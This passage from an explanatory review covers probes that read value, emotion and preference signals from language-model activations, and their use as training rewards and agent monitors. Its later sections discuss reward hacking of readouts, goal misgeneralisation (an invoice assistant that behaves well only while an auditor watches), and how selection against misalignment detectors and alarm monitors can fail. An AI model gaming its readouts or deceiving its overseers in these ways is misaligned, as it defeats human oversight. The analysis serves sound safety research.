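They then set the top 1% of these coordinates to zero in the second layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its accuracy:

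| Test | Original | Value neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (facts) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (facts) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing a random 1% of the layer left accuracy on MATH500 at 77.0%. The researchers suggest that the value neurons are specifically related to reward, because removing them harmed reasoning but hardly affected factual recall.

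Another explanation is that reasoning takes more steps than recalling a fact. If the damage spoiled one token in a thousand, a 500-token solution would contain no spoiled tokens only 61% of the time, compared with 99.5% for a five-token fact. When the value neurons were zeroed in the fifth layer instead, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 1.2%. A model that had lost only its estimate of success should still solve some easy problems, so these neurons probably carry other information.

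Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They warn that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and that zeroing those coordinates could do a lot of damage whatever they represent. A probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might also select different neurons, they warn. In tests on the second layer, they disabled four other kinds of component known to have large effects, including some with very large activations. The biggest drop on MATH500 was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation for the value neurons' effect in that layer.

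### "Dopamine" neurons

Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between expected and actual reward. Xu and colleagues looked for a similar signal in language models, using changes in the model's chance of success as it works through a solution. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct answers estimates the value at that point, and the change in value across a paragraph is its temporal-difference (TD) error. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed from before a paragraph and 7 of 10 from after it, the TD error is about 0.5.

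They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. A small share of the coordinates was again enough. In their examples, the activation of one of these "dopamine neurons" peaks when the model finds a crucial step and dips when it makes a mistake.

Predicted and estimated errors are less closely related overall than the examples suggest. Their average rank correlation across all layers was only 0.28, and it fell to 0.15 when the researchers included any change above 0.1. This may be partly because estimates from a few attempts are noisy, which matters most for small changes. The probe can still help choose between possible next steps in a solution, which is closer to how a training reward is used.

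### Are these estimates present before reinforcement learning?

The original proposal was to read value from a model trained only to predict, but Xu and colleagues mostly studied models with further training, including some trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. To see whether the value neurons were present before such training, they compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Of the coordinates in the top 1% for either model, 28% were in the top 1% for both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. This suggests that the base model already had value-related information. But many of a coordinate's properties, such as unusually large activations, could survive further training, so the overlap does not show what the coordinates represent.

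*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers trained language models to navigate a maze whose contents had no obvious good or bad associations, then extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished ones. The punishment direction made words about failure and impossibility more likely and resembled the directions for negative emotions. Steering models with it made them describe themselves more negatively. The researchers argue that the base model already represents how well it is doing relative to its goals, and that reinforcement learning uses this representation.

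### Success is different from a good result

At best, all of these readouts measure whether a model will succeed at what it is trying to do. If a model agrees to forge an invoice for a hospital's purchasing manager and is good at forgery, an accurate readout will give a high value.

A model's chance of success can also differ from that of the people it is writing about. A model writing an excellent summary of a failing project should have a high estimate of its own success and a low estimate of the project's. Someone monitoring the project needs the second estimate, which the studies of value axes and value neurons did not test for.

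### Other people's beliefs and emotions

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that linear probes could read the beliefs of different agents in a text from a language model's activations. But an overseer could know what the purchasing manager believes without knowing how likely the fraud is to succeed.

Emotions are closer to value, since people are often pleased when things go well and worried when they don't. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

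These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol and said they felt great and the pain was gone. Raising the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg increased the reading for "terrified", even when measured on the user's own words. The reading reflected the user's situation rather than how the user felt. It comes close to representing how things are going for another person, though it may also reflect the model preparing a worried reply.

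Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps different people's emotions apart. They wrote 16 passages in which one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another, followed by a sentence that mentioned both people again. In the later layers, each mention reactivated the representation of that person's emotion and not the other's.

In generated dialogues where the human's and the assistant's emotions varied independently, the directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly unrelated to those for the other speaker's. But the current speaker's directions were almost the same whether the speaker was the human, the assistant or an unnamed character. The model therefore distinguishes emotions by whether they belong to the current speaker or the other one, and seems to have no special set of directions for itself.

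The same directions were also related to the model's own choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from a set of 64 activities. They also read the "blissful" direction, which had been learned from stories about characters, on the description of each activity. This reading had a correlation of 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred the activity, and steering with the direction strengthened that preference.

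An overseer would have trouble using these readings to track one person's emotions through a long record, because they mostly show the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the researchers suspect the classifier had learned quirks of its training data. They think the model may look up a person's emotion from earlier text when needed, or may store it in a form a linear probe can't read.

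Even a perfect measure of emotion would not be a measure of value. The purchasing manager may be frightened while the fraud is succeeding, and a seriously ill patient may be calm because nobody has explained the diagnosis.

### Preferences and utilities

Another approach is to find out what a model prefers and then look for that preference in its activations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², fitted so that the probability of preferring x to y is

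Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better and were less often circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

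Like values inferred from actions, these utilities have no fixed zero point, so they show which outcome a model would pick but not how well things are going.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict this utility from the model's activations at the end of the request. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Both probes did better than one trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model, a baseline for how well the wording alone predicts utility.

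The same experiments tested whether a model uses these activations for other characters. The researchers prompted Gemma to play six characters, including a mathematician and an evil character, and measured each character's utilities. They then applied the probe trained on the default assistant to the model's activations in each role. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that could track only the assistant's preferences should have done worse than guessing. The trained probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's utilities. For each of the other characters, the probe also predicted preferences better than the assistant's utilities did.

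The probe therefore detected something the characters share, and its output partly followed whichever character the model was playing. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities, compared with 75% for Gemma's default assistant.

Steering gave stronger results. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the words describing the first task and subtracted it from those describing the second. As they moved from strong negative to strong positive steering, the rate at which Gemma picked the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. Across the six characters, the average rose from about 5% to 95%. Steering could even make the evil character choose helpful tasks, which suggests that the direction does more than make the model follow its role.

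The results for other models were mixed. Steering did not have a similar effect on Qwen. A probe trained on Qwen's default assistant could not predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, or vice versa. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a similar probe could predict the preferences of versions fine-tuned to have other characters. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be more likely to reuse the same representation for different characters.

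The direction also measures something broader than a liking for tasks. It separated true statements from false ones, and prompting Gemma to play a compulsive liar reversed their order. An overseer who didn't know how the researchers had built the direction could mistake it for a truth probe.

### Separating the model's prospects from other people's

The studies of emotions and preferences suggest that language models often use the same directions for themselves and for the characters they write. This would help an overseer, because a probe fitted to a model's own choices might also reveal something about the people it predicts. But the meaning of the reading would depend on who was speaking. In the hospital's emails, it might describe the manager's position in one message and the auditor's in the next. If an AI assistant then summarised the emails, it might describe the assistant's own position.

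None of these studies measured a model's estimate of how likely another person is to succeed. The preference probe measures which tasks a character would choose, but a preference can stay the same when the chance of success changes. The manager, for example, wants the money just as much after the auditor arrives. The emotion directions respond to how people feel and to some features of their situation, but the researchers did not compare them with outcomes. The value axis and value neurons concern only the model's own success. Most of the experiments also used models trained to act as assistants, which may represent people differently from models trained only to predict text.

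A direct test could use records of negotiations or lawsuits whose known results are left out of the text. Researchers would train a probe to predict one side's eventual success and compare it with a predictor that sees only the wording. They would then ask the model easy and hard questions about each record. The difficulty of the questions should change the estimate of the model's own success but not the estimate of that side's success. The records should also include people who are confident but about to lose, because a probe that only detects confidence would get those cases wrong.

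## Using the readout as a training reward

To train another system on a readout, an overseer can get the score from a pretrained language model in two main ways. The overseer can use the probability that the model assigns to a response, or apply a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, as a linear probe does.

### Probabilities or activations

Ordinary reward models use a linear head, and engineers usually update the rest of the network along with it. The score for a response y to a prompt x is

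r(x,y) = u · h(x,y),

where h(x,y) is the list of activations after the last token and u is the head's weights. An implicit reward instead compares a language model's probabilities before and after training:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. With β = 0.1, a response that training has made ten times as probable scores 0.23. Direct preference optimization, the method that gave Jiang and colleagues' models a favourite word, works by training this score.

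Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models, with the same preference data and the same Bradley–Terry formula. They then measured how often each reward gave the better response the higher score, where guessing would give 50%:

| Trained on | Tested on | Linear head | Implicit reward |
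|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear head did better than the implicit reward when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed from chat to maths and code, the implicit reward scored about ten points higher. Razin and colleagues don't explain that advantage, so an overseer can't assume that a linear head is always the safer choice.

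### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same network must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the linear head, yet its language model never produced a correct route. They also proved that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while raising the probability of right answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, a right answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion need not rise above about three in a billion.

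Their own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a pair of responses changes the score of a third. They assume that the activations stay fixed and only the final layer learns. For a linear head, the change is proportional to

h(third) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)).

The reward depends only on the model's activations. Language models tend to produce similar activations for texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the preferred response is rewarded too.

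For an implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the responses share the same tokens. Suppose a model answers a question with one of four words, and training teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No" by raising the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowering that of "No" by 1. With β = 1 and invented starting probabilities:

| Answer | Before | After | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.73 | +0.60 |
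| Certainly | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.40 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.40 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.40 |

"Certainly" means the same as "Yes", but it loses probability because the four probabilities must add up to 1. It ends up with the same reward as "Never". Razin and colleagues proved more generally that, for one-token answers, the implicit reward is no better than guessing on answers missing from the training data, however well the activations capture meaning.

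With longer answers, the result can be worse than guessing. In another experiment, both rewards learned perfectly to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. On paraphrases of those sentences, the linear head was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

The problem comes from scoring a response by the probability of its own words. When Razin and colleagues instead asked the model whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, their main conclusions about linear heads still held.

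### Tests of the endogenous reward

The endogenous reward also adds up the log-probabilities of a response's words, but it needs no preference training. Li and colleagues derived it, computed it from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of paired responses. In the benchmark's hard comparisons, the better response has the plainer style, so a reward that favours length and formatting does badly.

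| Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-Reward, 340 billion parameters | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Tulu 2 DPO, 13 billion parameters | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
| Same Qwen model, asked if the answer is correct | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 64.6% |

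The endogenous reward needs no labels, so it is striking that it matched reward models trained on large sets of preferences. Its lead of 0.1 points is too small to matter. It scored much higher than Skywork-Reward on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) and somewhat lower on maths (56.7% against 60.6%).

The results on the hard comparisons are consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that scores based on the probabilities of a response's own words depend on its surface wording. On these comparisons, the endogenous reward did no better than guessing, and Tulu 2 DPO, whose score is an implicit reward, did worst of all. Asking the same Qwen model for a verdict worked best, although it was the weakest method on the easy comparisons. But the trained linear heads also struggled, so scores that are not based on word probabilities can be sensitive to style too. Razin and colleagues' explanation concerns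 what preference training does to a model, so it does not directly apply to the endogenous reward. A more direct test would compare both kinds of score on paraphrases of the same answers.

The endogenous reward also changes with the instructions in the prompt. On preferences from an academic setting, it was right 76.9% of the time when the prompt described that setting, but 30.4% of the time when the prompt described entertainment. An overseer can therefore use the prompt to specify whose standards to apply, but a poorly chosen description could reverse many of the judgments.

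Li and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, using a frozen copy to provide the reward. The trained copy's average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1% to 22.8%.

Much of this gain could come from making the model's answers less random, because the reward favours answers the model already finds likely. Low sampling temperature, which made chess networks play better than their sources, also reduces randomness. Li and colleagues compared the trained model with the original only at a temperature of 0.6. Running the original at lower temperatures would show how much of the improvement requires training. Their theory predicts that a second round, with the trained model supplying a new reward, would add nothing, because that model is already optimal for the reward its own logits imply.

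They also warn that this kind of training could reinforce a model's biases. The strength of this effect depends on the penalty that engineers usually subtract from the reward, which is k times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's. With log-probability as the reward, the best policy raises each original probability to the power 1 + 1/k and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model repeats a misconception 70% of the time and gives the right answer 10% of the time, training with k = 1 would raise the ratio of misconceptions to right answers from 7:1 to 49:1. With k = 0.01, the setting in Li and colleagues' experiment, a fully optimised model would almost never give the right answer.

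### Likelihood under a video model

A model that predicts video can provide a similar reward for robots and game-playing programs. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained such models on videos of experts and froze them. At each step, they rewarded an agent with the frozen model's log-probability for the next frame, given the preceding ones. The agent never received the task's own reward.

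Agents trained with this method, called VIPER, came close to expert level on 15 simulated control tasks. In seven Atari games, they approached the performance of agents trained on the game score. On six tasks with a simulated robot arm, they did better than agents trained on the true reward, which came too rarely to guide learning. A video model trained on two kinds of robot arm also gave useful rewards when one arm attempted a task that the model had seen only the other arm perform.

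However, the demonstrations were unusually good. For the control tasks and Atari games, the researchers trained experts on the true reward and kept only the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 runs. These demonstrations therefore met the condition of being near-optimal, which ordinary records of human behaviour often do not.

The most probable behaviour can also be unlike anything an expert does. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A typical series of 1,000 tosses has about 600 heads, but the most probable series is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular series with 600. An agent that only maximises likelihood would aim for the equivalent of all heads. To match the experts' whole range of behaviour, it needs a reward for variety, so VIPER adds a bonus for exploring, without which the agents' behaviour collapsed.

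Other failures came from quirks of the videos. The robot arm moved so little between frames that the video model gave high probability to a still arm, and agents trained on this reward rarely moved. Using every fourth frame helped. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent's score was always zero, so agents tended to behave erratically once the opponent scored a point. Hiding the scoreboard made them more stable. In both cases the reward measured resemblance to the videos rather than how well the agent was doing.

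*Dream2Reward* (2026) describes several later methods that use video models differently. Diffusion Reward favours situations in which a video model's predictions of what comes next are less uncertain, and GenReward compares the agent's video with one of the goal. *Dream2Reward* itself predicts the change a successful action would produce and compares it with the change that occurred. Low uncertainty does not guarantee progress. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced GenReward, reports a test in which an agent trained with Diffusion Reward grasped a puck and moved it away from the target.

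Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, compared several of these rewards on 16 simulated robot tasks. They kept each task's own reward for success and added a video-based reward to it. These are the success rates at the end of training:

| Added reward | MetaWorld (12 tasks) | ManiSkill (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
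| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND (predicted progress) | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR (the paper's own method) | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Adding VIPER's reward made the agents perform worse than adding nothing. Sensitivity to lighting may be part of the reason. On MetaWorld, a strong change in lighting shifted VIPER's reward for expert videos by 49.7%, while shuffling nearby frames lowered it by only 10.2%. The comparison comes from the DiTaR paper, where there was more reason to tune DiTaR than its rivals. Still, the result shows that a reward that worked alone in one set of tasks can hurt performance when used as a supplement in another.

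### Rewarding progress

DiTaR scores how well the latest frames match its model's predictions for the task. Unlike VIPER, it rewards an increase in this score since a moment earlier, so a motionless robot gets almost no reward, even if its pose matches well. Agents learned more slowly on several tasks when they were rewarded for the score itself.

With a value readout, there is the same choice between rewarding the readout itself and rewarding the change in it. Suppose a chess program receives the readout as a reward after every move. In a position worth 0.9, it would earn a total of about 36 by shuffling its pieces for 40 moves, but only about 5 by winning in five. If it instead receives the change in the readout after each move, its total reward is the last reading minus the first, however long the game takes.

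Rewarding changes in the readout is a form of the shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described. If the system is also rewarded for the true result, and the shaping follows their formula exactly, the best policy stays the same even when the readout is wrong, though a bad readout can still slow or temporarily misdirect learning. VIPER lacks this protection because it rewards likelihood itself. An overseer also loses it when nobody can judge the outcome, because the readout is then the whole reward and its mistakes determine what the system learns to do.

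### Value models trained in advance

Engineers who train a language model on human preferences often also train a reward model, which scores complete responses, and a critic, which estimates the value of partial ones. The critic normally learns alongside the policy. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single value model on the preference data, using TD learning, and froze it before training the policy. They call this method Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO).

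They compared it with standard methods, including PPO, which trains a critic in the usual way, and GRPO, which scores several complete responses to each prompt and has no critic. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on three tests of chat quality:

| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.90 | 20.6% | 34.4% |
| PPO | 7.55 | 36.3% | 35.0% |
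| GRPO | 7.53 | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| DVPO | 7.72 | 39.2% | 42.6% |

DVPO also cut memory use by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%. The frozen value model identified the preferred response in 68.1% of new pairs, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic. On a different dataset, the figures were 63.3% and 57.5%.

Huang and colleagues argue that training a critic later adds no information, because the critic learns about preferences only from the reward model, which learned from the same data. That is true of preferences, but the value of a partial response also depends on the policy that will finish it. As training improves the policy, a frozen value model could therefore come to underestimate difficult but promising partial responses.

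Their proof does not settle this, because it assumes the frozen model's values are already close to the current policy's. In practice, they give the value model examples of the policy's other answers, from which it can infer how capable the policy is. They acknowledge that a frozen model may fail if the policy changes a lot, and suggest occasionally updating the model with new preferences. The good results show that the mismatch was tolerable over a fairly short period of training on chat.

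### Choosing steps with a probe

A readout can also improve results without any training of the policy, by choosing among its outputs. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* did this with the probe for "dopamine neurons", which predicts whether a paragraph has raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. After each paragraph of a maths solution, the language model wrote four possible continuations, and the program kept the one with the highest predicted gain. These are the average accuracies of three models on MATH500:

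| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest reading from the dopamine probe | 72.3% |
| Model's own estimate that the step is correct | 67.3% |
| Random choice among the four | 66.1% |
| Most common final answer among several solutions | 65.0% |
| Implicit reward | 63.5% |
| No alternatives, always the likeliest token | 61.3% |

The probe scored about six points higher than random choice, which is the fair baseline. This comparison slightly favours the probe, because its result is for the best layer. The implicit reward, which compared the model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, did worse than random choice. This is another case in which reading activations worked better than using word probabilities.

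### Training on a probe's output

A probe can also supply the training reward, as in Prasad and colleagues' work on false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Their system first uses other probes to find claims that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and the reward probe scores the result. The probes use attention to weigh some tokens more than others, so they are not simple linear readouts. The original model also rates whether the response is readable and on topic, and the final reward is the product of these ratings and the probe's score.

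The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model being more truthful when it answered questions without corrections. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 points came from the corrections themselves. The 58% figure also relied on picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and with its corrections inserted, reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

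The probes' scores were more informative than the model's explicit judgments. When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose among 256 attempts by the untrained model, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings of its attempts.

They also checked whether the policy had learned to raise its probe scores without improving. The reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged more corrections successful as training went on, and the rate was still rising when training ended at 360 steps. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. In blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their overall quality had not changed much. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes. If it consistently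 labeled some kind of false claim as true, the probes could have learned the same mistake, and these checks would have missed it.

### Why optimisation spoils an accurate readout

A readout that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still be misleading on the outputs that training selects. Suppose the true quality of a system's responses has a standard deviation of 1, and the readout equals that quality plus an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The readout's correlation with true quality is then 0.71, which is higher than that of many of the probes described earlier.

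If we keep the response with the highest reading out of 100, its reading will average about 3.5, but its true quality will average only about 1.8 above the mean. Picking the highest reading favors both high quality and errors that raise the reading, and since quality and error vary equally, each contributes half. Choosing by true quality would have given 2.5.

In this example more selection still improves quality, although the readout overstates it more and more. The outcome changes if the readout has a rare but serious flaw. Suppose that one response in 1,000 uses a trick that earns a reading of 8, although its true quality is 2 below the mean:

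| Responses to choose from | Reading without the trick | True quality without the trick | True quality with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −2.0 |

Before training, a test on 200 responses would miss the trick 82% of the time, so the overseer would probably not notice the flaw. When the system can choose from 10,000 responses, it uses the trick almost every time. Reinforcement learning can select even more strongly because it changes the policy, so a response that the original policy would have produced once in a billion attempts can become common.

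Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised language models against a small one, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For choosing the best of n responses, the large model's score closely followed

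d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), so an overseer who knew the constants could stop there. Estimating them requires some trusted judgments of the optimised outputs, which are hard to obtain in the cases where an overseer most needs a readout.

The experiments with the endogenous reward, VIPER, DVPO and Gemma all took their training signal from a frozen network separate from the policy. A policy can raise such a reading only by changing its outputs, so an overseer can examine those outputs for tricks. If the readout instead uses the activations of the network being trained, training can change those activations as well as the outputs, and the readout can stop being informative.

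Freezing a readout does not keep it accurate on new kinds of output, though. Prasad and colleagues credit their frozen probes and their checks for natural text with making it easier for the policy to learn good corrections than to exploit the probes. They add that this might change with more optimisation. The best protection is to keep collecting reliable judgments of the trained policy's outputs and to refit the readout when its scores differ from them, just as trial and error corrects an overestimate of an action's value. This requires more expensive labels, but the readout can reduce the number needed by identifying outputs that now score unusually high.

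### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfectly accurate readout would not ensure that the system learned to want what the readout measures. Training only favours behaviour that earned high rewards in the situations that came up. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in all those situations, the reward cannot determine which one the system learns. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

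Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the agents were correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past it to the end of the level.

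The same could happen at the hospital with the dishonest purchasing manager if engineers trained an AI assistant to process invoices, using a perfect readout of what an informed overseer would approve of as the reward. If an auditor checked every invoice during training, an assistant that paid only genuine invoices could earn the same reward as one that paid whatever the auditor would accept. The two would behave differently only when the auditor was absent or could be deceived. A more accurate readout would not help, because it would give the training cases the same scores.

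Training on cases where the goals lead to different behaviour would help. An example is an invoice that would fool the auditor but not an informed overseer. The readout would also have to be accurate on those cases, and the engineers would have to think of them in advance. Otherwise, they might not find out what the assistant had learned until it was handling real payments.

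## Using the readout to monitor an agent

When an overseer uses a readout as a monitor, a bad reading triggers a review but does not affect the agent's training. Training therefore does not push the agent towards outputs that get falsely good readings.

### Selecting agents that pass

Some pressure remains, because developers who discard every agent that sets off alarms will keep the ones whose faults the monitor misses. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an invented example to compare this kind of selection with training. In the example, developers have many ideas for training an AI system, and 10% of those ideas produce an aligned system, meaning it pursues the goals the developers intended. Their test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

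If the developers try ideas at random and keep the first system that passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned (odds of 0.1 × 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.1). If they instead train systems to pass, and a small change to the weights is enough to pass, training will mostly make misalignment undetectable, and the chance of alignment will stay near 10%. The post derives the 50% from its assumptions but offers the 10% only as a likely outcome.

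Selection helps less when the test is weak. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter pointed out that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case there may be no aligned system to select. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that nearly every training objective is somewhat related to alignment, and that developers should train on some measures and hold others in reserve. An overseer with several readouts could do the same, as long as the readouts don't share errors.

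### A sudden fall in value

After each step, the simplest alarm subtracts the previous value estimate from the current one. If no reward arrives during the step, this difference is the TD error. The alarm goes off when the difference is below a limit such as −0.2. For example, a chess move that lowers the estimate from 0.59 to 0.30 would set it off.

This alarm misses slow declines, since ten falls of 0.05 each stay below the limit. It misses a harmful plan that is going well, such as the purchasing manager's fraud at the hospital. It also gives false alarms when an action reveals bad news without causing it. If a doctor orders a scan that shows a tumour, the estimate falls, although ordering the scan was right.

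Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a related alarm with their robot probe, which estimates how much of a task remains. The alarm compares this estimate with how much should remain, given the average length of successful runs. If those runs average 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100, so a reading of 0.8 puts the robot 0.3 behind schedule. Unlike a step-by-step comparison, this can detect a slow decline.

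On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe identified failed runs with an AUROC of about 0.91. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it flagged none of the failures by a quarter of the way through each run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. Robometer, a separate vision-language model that judges progress from video, flagged 33% by the end, or 72% after further training that included failures. Robometer took about 550 milliseconds per reading, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for the probe.

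When a real robot arm poured coffee beans, the probe identified failed moments with an AUROC of 0.26, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same task. The researchers had only 20 pouring runs, so neither figure is reliable. They suggest that spills happen by chance and take up little of the camera image, so a spill may hardly change the activations.

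### A better action was available

A second design estimates the value of each available action and raises an alarm if the agent's choice falls short of the best by more than a set margin. If the club player attacks the king (estimated value 0.20) instead of exchanging queens (0.70), the gap is 0.50. Bad news usually sets off this alarm less often, because it tends to lower the estimates for all the actions. The comparison can also reveal a missed win in a position that already had a low estimate, as in the puzzles where Leela dropped the winning move.

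The alarm misses mistakes when the better action is not on the list. If the software only compares paying an invoice today with paying it tomorrow, it will not detect that the agent should have phoned the supplier. The alarm can also flag a good decision. In the hospital fraud, a readout of the manager's prospects would rank the last transfer highest, so the alarm would go off if the manager decided to stop.

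An excellent action can look bad if the readout predicts results for people who couldn't follow it up. For example, a readout fitted to club players would rate a chess position that takes five difficult moves to win lower than an even position. If a strong program sacrificed a piece to reach the winning position, the monitor would raise a false alarm.

Random errors also create gaps, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, as also happens in offline learning. The margin must therefore increase with the number of alternatives.

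### An action people would not take, or would regret

Monitoring software can use a model of human behaviour to flag unusual actions without estimating their value. It gives the model the agent's situation, reads off the probability that a person would take the agent's action, and raises an alarm if that probability is below, say, 1 in 1,000. AlphaGo's move 37 would have set off the alarm, because the probability of a human playing it was about 1 in 10,000, yet it was a good move. More capable agents would probably cause more false alarms of this kind. The alarm would also miss harmful actions that people take often, such as approving invoices without reading them.

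A longer text generally has a lower probability, so the software should compare an email's probability with what is typical for emails of that length. If each token of a 200-token email has a probability of 0.5, the whole email has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, even if it is ordinary.

Another version uses the model to predict what would follow the agent's action and raises an alarm if signs of regret are likely. For example, records often show people restoring a backup or apologising after they delete the wrong file. Unusual actions that people are normally glad of would not set off the alarm. But if club chess players usually lose after a certain sacrifice and regret it, the monitor would still raise a false alarm when a program that can make the sacrifice work plays it.

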